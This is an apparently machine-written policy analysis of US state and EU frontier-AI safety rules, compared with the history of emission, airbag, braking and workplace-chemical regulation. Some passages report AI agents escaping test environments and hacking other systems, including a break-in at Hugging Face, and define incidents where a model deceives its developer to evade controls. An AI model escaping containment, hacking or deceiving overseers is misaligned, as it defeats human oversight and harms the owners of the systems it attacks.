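A passage in one company's document is weak evidence of common practice. It may also be relevant to a measure without meeting it. For example, a model card might mention that an outside group tested a model for three days, which is relevant to the Code's rule on outside evaluators but far less time than the Code recommends. A published policy shows what a company promised, which may differ from what it did. Stelling and colleagues state that they did not assess compliance.

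Five companies also don't represent the whole industry. Suppose there are 12 companies and 10 measures, and exactly five companies match each measure. That makes 50 matches, so the average company matches only about four of the ten measures. Although every measure has a precedent, a law mandating all ten would require a lot more of the typical company, and perhaps of every company, because a different five could match each measure.

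CSET pointed to the lack of defined limits on risk and to an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological terrorism or cyberattacks, and even those tests seemed to lack validity. Papadatos adds that no company's framework fully covered the four risks that the Code requires companies to address: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

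CSET's phrase is therefore fair for the typical developer, and for risk estimation it seems fair even for the leaders. But it overstates how new frameworks, thresholds and outside tests were to the leaders, who already had them in some form. The mapping is most useful as evidence of feasibility, because if at least five companies had described something like a measure in their own documents, it is hard to call the whole idea unworkable.

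The Code's standard can also rise without the industry's agreement, which a comparison with company documents from a single date would miss. The Code requires model tests and risk modelling to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology that "goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" means the methods that developers themselves accept as best. If a university group publishes a better way to find hidden abilities in a model, developers may have to use it even though none of them does so yet. This only works if the AI Office knows the research well enough to notice when a developer has fallen behind. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework.

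### What developers still decide

In all four systems, the company still makes the most important decision, which is how much risk is unacceptable. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, and each finds that its model gives an amateur modest help with a biological weapon. The first developer's framework treats modest help as unacceptable, while the second's treats only expert-level help that way. The first must add safeguards before release, and the second can release its model as it is. Both comply with SB 53. Under the Code, the second would have to justify its threshold to the AI Office, which could find the justification inadequate, but there is no official limit set in advance.

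Papadatos contrasts this with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. He accepts that regulators cannot yet set such limits for every AI risk, because the methods for estimating those risks are too immature.

Developers also keep a good deal of control over what the public sees. The state laws let them remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, though they must describe and justify what they removed. Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they need to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this for reducing public scrutiny. European officials may therefore know much more about a model than Californian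 officials do, even though the European public sees less than the Californian public.

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The freedom the state laws leave developers is consistent with that aim, and it also makes the laws' effect depend heavily on what the companies choose to write.

### What has changed since the laws took effect

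The AI Safety Index credited five developers with new or fuller frameworks before the legal deadlines. At least four of them already had a framework, so the visible change for them was in its content. The fifth, xAI, is a better test of whether the laws bring lagging developers up to standard, because Tran had expected SB 53 to force it to be more open. The index's reviewers still gave its framework a D.

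Mistral, a French developer that supported the Code in 2025, got an F for its framework. The grade may partly reflect the Code's publication rule. The reviewers grade what companies disclose, and a company can comply with the Code by sending its framework to the AI Office and publishing very little.

There is no official public count of the incidents developers have reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries in January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

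Whether OpenAI would have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face depends on how the rules define an incident. Under SB 53, the break-in would be a critical safety incident if it had injured someone or done over $1 billion in damage. Otherwise it would count only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's first summary could therefore omit some of the year's most alarming events even if every developer obeyed the law. The Code, by contrast, requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days.

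The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex shows what might decide a case under SB 53. The law excuses a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework, so OpenAI's claim that it had always meant the narrower requirement would help only if a court read the framework that way. State enforcement also faces federal opposition. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

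The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

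The European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such testing because it exempts research.

The lawyers' argument has some force, since the Act regulates models on the market and a company may test a model that it never sells. But under the Code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Code also lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. However, the Code cannot extend the Act, so the Commission's case may depend on whether the models involved were versions of products on the EU market or intended for it. If the exemption covers all testing before release, Europe's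 otherwise stricter rules would not apply when a model may be at its most dangerous and least understood.

### Why high compliance may mean little

When the first audits and official reports appear, they may well show that developers mostly obey the law. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against taking comfort from similar findings about treaties. Other scholars had observed that countries usually keep their treaty commitments, even without much threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that countries may comply because many treaties require little more than what those countries would have done anyway.

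They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. This is close to how much a rule adds to what developers already did. They also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a country that has to give up more has more to gain by cheating.

The earlier example of three developers with safety efforts of 8, 6 and 2 shows both points. Suppose each extra point of effort costs a developer 1. A developer complies if doing so costs no more than the penalty, and otherwise pays the penalty and changes nothing.

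| Level of the rule | Penalty | Developers that comply | Effort added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 11 |

Every developer complies with the first rule, but it adds nothing to what they already did. The third rule has the lowest compliance but adds more than either of the first two. Raising the penalty to 7 gets the last developer to comply and adds another 7 points.

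In the enacted laws, stricter rules roughly go with larger penalties. New York removed its ban on dangerous releases and cut its penalties at the same time. The EU's rules are stricter and its fines are much larger. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Papadatos doubted that even the EU's fines would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

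The comparison with treaties fits the Code better than SB 53, because signing the Code, like signing a treaty, is voluntary. A developer can avoid SB 53 only by leaving the law's scope. Meta's refusal to sign the Code is weak evidence that it requires something burdensome, though a company might also refuse for legal or political reasons.

The warning applies especially to laws that hold a developer to its own framework, because the developer can improve its record by promising less. Suppose one company makes 40 specific promises and breaks two, while another makes five vague ones and keeps them all. The second company would look better in an Illinois audit. To learn whether the law had changed anything, a reader would have to compare each framework with the company's earlier ones and look for steps that set the company back, such as delaying a release because a test required by its framework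 had gone badly.

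## Car rules that went beyond manufacturers' practice, and car rules that copied it

The US government has sometimes required car manufacturers to do things they said were impossible, and at other times only what they were already doing. Both kinds of rule applied to much the same companies, so they are easier to compare than rules from different industries. Car regulators can measure exhaust in grams and crash speeds in miles per hour, but AI regulators lack comparable measures.

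### The exhaust limits of 1970

Federal law at first followed the industry, because in the 1960s officials could set emission limits only as strict as existing technology allowed. A cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that the technology had meandered until regulation "took it by the hand and gave it a good pull", as quoted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a D.C. Circuit ruling on the law that came next.

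Manufacturers had little commercial reason to cut emissions quickly. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* cites Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, who wrote in 1970 that he supported regulation because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, accusing them of conspiring to delay emission controls.

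On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the 1975 limits at 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, and a car had to meet them for 50,000 miles.

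Congress knew this was a technology-forcing standard, and the limits were described at the time as "drastic medicine". Congress therefore included what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, if manufacturers had tried in good faith, the technology was not available, and a delay was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences would study progress independently.

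Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors all asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. Manufacturers and their suppliers had by then tested 500 vehicles with various control systems. Only one had met both limits, and nobody had driven a test car for the full 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, still refused the requests. His staff had predicted how the cars would perform with the formula

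emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To estimate the emissions of Ford's cars after 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied their emissions after 4,000 miles by about 0.8, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles, the estimate for 50,000 miles would be 0.24 grams with the EPA's factor, well within the limit, and 0.75 grams with the Academy's, nearly twice the limit.

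The manufacturers went to court, and in February 1973 the judges sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that the agency could base its decision on predictions of technical progress, but held that it had to show its method was reliable. He reasoned that an unnecessary year's delay would do modest environmental harm, because the 1974 limits already required much cleaner cars. If the EPA refused the delay and the technology then failed, the failure could put people out of work and hurt whichever manufacturer had prepared best. It might even increase pollution, if drivers kept their old cars to avoid new ones that stalled.

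Ruckelshaus decided again in April 1973. According to his decision, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), every manufacturer still said that catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases, were not ready to meet the limits. Manufacturers warned of widespread production stoppages in the first year, and Chrysler expected a large share of converters to fail on the road. Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and thought a limited start in California was feasible.

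Ruckelshaus granted the year but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

He expected most models to meet the national limits without converters, but every passenger car shipped to California, about a tenth of US sales, would need one. Manufacturers could then learn to mass-produce converters without risking their whole output. In fact, nearly all manufacturers adopted them for 1975.

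The original limits took much longer. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to keep the current standards from 1977 through 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). In 1977 Congress set new dates of 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for a slightly relaxed limit on nitrogen oxides, and 1983 for carbon monoxide, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, which represents makers of emission controls. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the three-way converter, which also controls nitrogen oxides, to 1981.

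The hydrocarbon limit therefore took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit eight. The delays do not prove that manufacturers could not have met the 1975 deadline, since companies given more time have less reason to hurry. The manufacturers had clearly been too pessimistic about putting converters into production. Even the interim limits roughly halved the emissions allowed from a new car, so a technology-forcing standard can achieve a lot even when companies meet it years late.

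### Why manufacturers took the threat seriously

Gerard and Lave (2005) study this episode in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, and the National Academies cite them on what such policies need to work. One obvious requirement is a credible threat. The EPA could legally stop manufacturers from selling cars that failed, but the car industry supported about one in seven American jobs, and Leventhal thought the government would "undoubtedly never" shut it down.

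A toy example suggests why companies might spend heavily anyway. Suppose two manufacturers each decide whether to develop a converter, at a cost of 3. If neither does, the government postpones the limits. If only one does, the government enforces them. The company with the converter gains sales worth 5, for a net gain of 2, and the other loses 8. The first manufacturer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival develops a converter | Rival does not |
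|---|---|---|
| First manufacturer develops one | −3 | 2 |
| First manufacturer does not | −8 | 0 |

Each company does better by developing the converter, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither did. The government only has to threaten to punish one company that falls behind, which is much more believable than a threat to shut down the whole industry. Competition therefore pushes both companies to comply, whereas in the earlier example it pushed both AI developers to cut their safety programmes.

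Manufacturers could escape this pressure by agreeing that none of them would comply, which resembles what the Justice Department had accused them of doing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement of that case prohibited them from exchanging unpublished policies on control devices and from filing joint statements with emission regulators. The settlement probably made such an agreement harder to maintain.

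The pressure also disappears if the government rescues the straggler. Leventhal noted that Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If any of the three big manufacturers failed to meet the standard in 1974, he expected officials to lower it to a level the straggler could reach. Ford would then be stuck with more expensive cars that performed worse. In the example, if a rescue leaves the straggler with a gain of 1 and its better-prepared rival with a loss of 3, neither company has any reason to develop the converter.

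The California limits made the threat smaller and easier to carry out. A manufacturer that failed to meet them would lose the California market while its factories kept supplying the others. It would also lose customers to rivals, including the Japanese companies Honda and Toyo Kogyo, whose new engines could achieve very low emissions without a converter.

A government might likewise find it easier to keep one AI developer's model off the market while rivals comply than to halt the whole industry. It would need a test that clearly shows which developers comply. The exhaust limits provided such a test, but most AI safety rules do not.

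### The interlock and the airbag

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety under a 1966 law. Around 1970 it decided to require passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The airbag was the most promising of these. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court struck down most of the first rule because its crash test was not objective enough.

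The ruling left manufacturers with another option, the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, reports that NHTSA had not wanted the device. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed it, and the agency added it as an option after company officials met President Richard Nixon. It appeared in cars of the 1974 model year, and drivers hated it.

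Safety campaigners estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. But in 1974, after many complaints, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring them or any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself a veto over later safety rules, but the courts eventually found that veto unconstitutional.

The interlock failed mainly because voters noticed it every time they started the car, whereas a catalytic converter is out of sight. Technology and industry resistance played little part, since manufacturers could build the interlock and one had asked for it. AI safeguards also differ in how visible they are. Customers would never notice better protection of model weights, but they would quickly notice a filter that blocked many harmless requests, and might persuade legislators to remove it.

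Wearing a seat belt became normal through state laws that required people to buckle up. NHTSA later found that the largest gains in lives saved by vehicle safety technology came when states introduced these laws.

The airbag took much longer. In 1977 the government issued a new rule requiring passive restraints starting in the 1980s, and let manufacturers choose the technology. They planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic seat belts, most of which people could unbuckle and leave unbuckled. In 1981, under President Ronald Reagan, NHTSA withdrew the rule, saying so many people might detach the belts that it could not be sure the rule would have any benefit.

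The insurer State Farm sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. The agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags, or automatic belts that people could not easily detach. The Court required the agency to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order airbags.

The government wanted to abolish the rule because manufacturers had chosen a weak method to comply with it. The same could happen to a broad AI safety duty if developers meet it with a test that finds nothing and their critics conclude that testing is useless. To prevent this, a regulator needs the power to reject methods that defeat the purpose of the duty.

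NHTSA originally set a deadline of July 1973 for protecting people in front seats. In 1984 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic restraints, starting with 1987 models. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat-belt laws, but too few did. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

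Mashaw and Harfst think this deference to the industry's timetable may well have led to more deaths. NHTSA estimated that airbags saved roughly 2,500 people in 2002. The delay's effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because airbags of the 1970s would have been less refined and old cars take many years to leave the road. Seat belts saved far more people in 2002, about 14,600.

### How NHTSA came to require what manufacturers already did

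The interlock and the airbag are part of a larger change that Mashaw and Harfst traced over NHTSA's first 50 years. The agency began by setting demanding standards, turned to recalls of defective cars in the 1970s and 1980s, and returned to writing rules around 2000. By then it mostly required equipment that was already spreading through the market. Mashaw and Harfst use "technology forcing" broadly, for any safety feature that manufacturers would not have pursued on their own, even if the technology existed.

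They attribute the first change largely to the courts. Between 1968 and 1978, NHTSA lost six of the ten challenges to its rules. Manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply, and judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology worked. Such evidence was very hard to find for a technology that nobody yet had to use.

Requiring data from vehicles that already use a safety technology can set that technology back, as happened with antilock brakes for heavy trucks. In the 1970s, NHTSA adopted a rule that in practice required these brakes. In 1978, a court ruled that the agency needed more convincing data from vehicles already using them. American manufacturers then stopped developing them, and one supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984.

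Manufacturers in Europe and Australia carried on with antilock brakes, and their experience eventually gave NHTSA the evidence for a new antilock rule, which it adopted in 1995. In 2009 it set stopping distances for most large trucks that were close to those it had first proposed almost 40 years earlier. A court could likewise demand proof that a safeguard required by an AI rule works on models whose developers have had no reason to use it.

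Judges upheld recalls much more readily. NHTSA had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, even if it did not know why and nobody had been hurt. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. Yet recalls dealt with a small part of the danger, since the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4% of crashes in a later survey for Congress.

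Political pressure had the same effect. The law that banned the interlock also strengthened the agency's recall powers. White House officials began to demand cost-benefit analyses of new standards but not of recalls. Inside NHTSA, lawyers and analysts gained power over engineers, and the head of the rulemaking office, who strongly favoured strict standards, had to move to a research centre in East Liberty, Ohio. Reagan had promised the car industry relief from regulation, and Representative John Dingell used his control of a House committee to block attempts to revive the agency's work.

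Congress later began ordering NHTSA to write specific rules, and the agency issued eight major ones between 2003 and 2013. Mashaw and Harfst found that all eight largely required technology that manufacturers already used, had promised to use, or could easily adopt.

The best example is the 2007 rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Manufacturers had fitted it to 29% of 2006 models and planned to reach 71% by 2011. The rule required 95% in 2011 and, with a few exceptions, 100% from 2012. About 98% of existing systems already met its technical standard. NHTSA still credited the rule with preventing 1,547 to 2,534 deaths a year, assuming that manufacturers would otherwise never have gone above 71%.

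Mashaw and Harfst extended the trend and concluded that the industry would probably have reached 100% between 2012 and 2015 anyway. Their objection is about the baseline, and hypothetical figures for the years after 2011 show how much the baseline matters.

| Model year | Cars with stability control without the rule | With the rule | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 71% | 95% | 24 points |
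| 2012 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| 2013 | 87% | 100% | 13 points |
| 2014 | 94% | 100% | 6 points |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

On these figures, the rule adds 63 points in total, whereas NHTSA assumed it would add 29 points every year indefinitely. The real effect would equal about two years of the benefit the agency claimed.

That is still a lot, because if 29 points prevent 1,547 to 2,534 deaths, 63 points prevent roughly 3,400 to 5,500 over the lives of those cars. Mashaw and Harfst call the safety effects of such rules modest and perhaps illusory, but accept that the rules may have sped up adoption. Requiring a very effective safeguard even a few years early can do more good than a stricter rule about something less important. Such rules also bring safety equipment to cheap cars sooner, since manufacturers tend to introduce it in luxury models.

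Coglianese, who also studied planning duties in other industries, disputes parts of this history. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial number of regulations and that recalls had not increased after its court defeats. But he also found that NHTSA issued an average of 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade and 19 in its second. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of how much each one requires. Their case studies support this reply better than they support the claim that the courts caused the change, since Congress, the White House and public opinion were all pushing in the same direction.

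Congress had told the agency to base even its first standards on existing ones. NHTSA later studied 18 life-saving technologies associated with its car standards. Manufacturers had introduced every one before the relevant standard, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when that standard took effect.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted enough. In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, brokered a promise from 20 manufacturers to fit it to nearly all their vehicles sold in the United States.

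The car manufacturers kept their commitment on automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they reached the target for lighter vehicles several years ago, and that Stellantis, the last company with heavier vehicles still to equip, has now finished too. This is a better record than AI developers have on the White House commitments, perhaps partly because the manufacturers agreed on a percentage, a date and a performance test, so anyone could see whether a company had fallen short.

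But the performance test was easy. Cars were tested at 12 and 25 mph, and a system passed if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. A system that slowed the car from 12 mph to 2 mph would pass even if it did nothing at 25 mph.

In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set a minimum standard for automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA issued one, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the standard's requirements.

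| | Promise of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | At least 95% of each company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 45 mph |
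| Deadline | 2023 up to 8,500 pounds, 2026 up to 10,000 pounds | September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers |

The gap is larger than it looks from the speeds alone. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car has about six times as much at 62 mph as at 25 mph. The system also has to recognise the danger from much further away. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

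The rule therefore departs from the pattern Mashaw and Harfst described, and the industry's response was more like that of the 1970s. The main trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and a small manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In November 2024 the agency made small changes and kept the deadline. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called the decision "disastrous" and said the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety.

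On 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The new administration wanted to re-examine the rule, and in February the court put the case on hold.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. In the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on braking when there is no danger, which could cause crashes and turn drivers against the device, as happened with the interlock.

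The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. It also complained that the department seeking the delay is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The test results give the manufacturers' objection some support, but they come from 2025 models, built four years before the deadline. In 1972 hardly any test car met the exhaust limits either. Manufacturers who expect an extension also have less reason to solve the problem by 2029, as Leventhal's worry about late relaxation would suggest.

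If NHTSA's estimate is right, two more years of cars that fall short of the standard would mean about 720 additional deaths over the lives of those cars. The number would be lower if manufacturers improve their systems anyway, as some are doing. IIHS reports that many current systems perform far better than the 2016 promise required and can typically detect pedestrians. It attributes part of the improvement to its own published ratings, which it has made stricter over time.

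The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. Until NHTSA adopts a final version, the September 2029 deadline remains the law, and the industry's lawsuit remains on hold.

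## Workplace chemical limits and tanker hulls set by law

Rules on chemicals in workplace air also allow a comparison between copied and demanding standards. In 1971 the US government adopted hundreds of limits that originated in a private association's list, and most are still in force. In 1974 it cut one of them, for the gas vinyl chloride, from 500 parts per million to 1, although manufacturers said they could not comply. Congress set another demanding standard in 1990, when it required new oil tankers to have two hulls instead of one.

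### Limits copied from a private list

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing federal rules and "national consensus" standards without hearings or public comment. It adopted about 425 limits on air contaminants in 1971, according to a federal appeals court's decision in *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). Most came from rules for government contractors. According to OSHA, those rules had copied a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, which is a private association despite its name.

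ACGIH's limits, called threshold limit values, are the concentrations in the air at which the association believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without harm. When OSHA adopted these limits, it was adopting health standards if ACGIH's committee had chosen them on that basis, but codifying industry practice if the committee had mostly written down what factories already achieved.

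Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested which description was more accurate. ACGIH publishes a volume that gives the evidence for each limit. Roach and Rappaport looked up the studies of human exposure cited in the 1976 edition and kept those that reported how much of the chemical people had breathed, how many people were studied, and how many suffered the effect the limit was meant to prevent. They then repeated this on a smaller scale with the 1986 edition.

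| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people with usable data | 158 | 72 |
| Share of people affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure, as a multiple of the limit, and the share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposure measured in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

r² measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 1976 data, whether people's exposure was above or below the limit gave almost no indication of how many would be affected. But the limits followed the exposures researchers had found, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits were "guides of levels which have been achieved" and not thresholds of safety.

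The match between limits and exposures has another possible explanation. Factories probably take more care with mercury than with acetone, and a committee concerned only with health would also set a lower limit for mercury. Limits and exposures would then rise and fall together even if neither was based on the other.

This explanation cannot account for the number of people affected below the limits. Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's stated reasons for 28 limits with the original papers and found that researchers had already reported adverse effects at exposures below 21 of the limits. For example, the committee set a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that.

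Many of the groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and some of the effects were as mild as a sore throat. Roach and Rappaport also studied later editions than the one OSHA copied. However, ACGIH has usually lowered its limits when it changed them, so the 1968 values were probably no safer.

Roach and Rappaport could only guess why the committee chose such limits. A former chairman had praised "realistic" limits that avoided "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". Other critics alleged that companies had influenced the committee's deliberations, which would be closer to regulatory capture. Roach and Rappaport thought companies probably had some influence but could not tell how much.

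ACGIH maintains that its values rest on health alone. The same former chairman claimed that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm while exposures stayed within the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, if that was true, the association had cut its benzene limit from 100 ppm to 10. ACGIH also objects to how governments use its list. Its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* states that the values "are not regulatory or consensus standards", and the association thinks a government should study costs and available controls before turning them into law. OSHA did no such study in 1971 because Congress had let it skip that step.

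Copying the list may still have protected some workers. If a limit is close to the average exposure, many workplaces will be above it, and a law that enforces it makes them reduce exposure. Workers at an average plant gain nothing, although they may believe the government has found their air safe.

### How the limits became outdated

After the first two years, OSHA could change a limit only through a much slower process. It had to publish a proposal, take comments, hold a hearing if anyone asked for one, and support its decision with substantial evidence. By 1988 it had issued only 24 rules for particular substances, a pace at which reviewing 400 more would have taken nearly three centuries.

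OSHA therefore tried to update the limits all at once, again using ACGIH's list. In January 1989 it issued a standard for 428 substances, which lowered 212 limits, created 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too weak. The main federation of trade unions also sued, partly because it thought the new limits didn't protect workers enough.

In July 1992 the court struck down the whole standard. The judges accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one proceeding, but held that it had to justify each limit separately. The 1971 limits came back into force, and the Clinton administration did not appeal, according to the environmental newsletter Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly.

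In October 2014, OSHA asked the public how to update its chemical exposure limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals. It said that 95% of them had not changed since 1971 (OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)*, 2014). On its website, OSHA calls many of the limits "outdated and inadequate" and says it has set new limits through the full procedure for only 16 substances since 1970. David Michaels, then head of the agency, advised employers to consult newer lists because complying with OSHA's "antiquated" limits would not guarantee safety (Safety News Alert's *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits*).

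Many large companies now set stricter limits of their own, so the old legal limits add little or nothing for them. The legal limits can still matter for a careless employer, but that employer can also truthfully say it meets the federal standard.

Congress made it easy for OSHA to copy existing chemical limits but hard to revise them afterward. It could have avoided much of the problem by giving the copied limits an expiry date, or by letting OSHA replace them as easily as it had adopted them. A law that codifies AI safety frameworks is less likely to have this particular problem if it refers to each developer's current framework instead of setting a fixed number.

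### The vinyl chloride limit

Manufacturers turn vinyl chloride into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic used in products such as pipes and flooring. The industry had long limited workplace exposure to 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1961 Dow Chemical, a leading producer, recommended a limit of 50 ppm after its scientists found liver irregularities in animals exposed to 100 ppm. The rest of the industry stayed at 500 ppm, according to a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975).

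In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. Other companies soon reported more deaths. In April OSHA issued an emergency limit for vinyl chloride of 50 ppm, the level Dow had recommended 13 years earlier. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association reported that mice had developed the same cancer at 50 ppm.

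If OSHA had codified the practice of the most careful company, it would have stopped at 50 ppm. Dow thought this was enough because it had found no cases of angiosarcoma among its own workers. But no expert who testified could name a safe level. In October OSHA set the permanent limit at an average of 1 ppm over an eight-hour day, about the lowest concentration that instruments could reliably detect.

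Manufacturers warned that the proposed rule would close plants and eliminate many jobs. A representative of Hooker Chemical testified that the company could not run its plants under the rule and expected at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*. The project collects industry warnings that it considers false alarms, so its selection is one-sided. Time's *Of Mice and Men*, published when OSHA announced the limit, cited a study that found about 2.2 million jobs and up to $90 billion of goods a year depended on PVC. Those figures covered everything connected with the plastic, not just what would be lost under the rule, but they made the threat of closures sound much worse.

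OSHA's own consultant also thought 1 ppm was unattainable. It judged that plants making vinyl chloride could get down to 2–5 ppm and plants making PVC to 10–15 ppm. Meeting the 2–5 ppm target would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, while trying to reach an undetectable level would raise it to 12.71 cents. The rule would cost around $1 billion in total.

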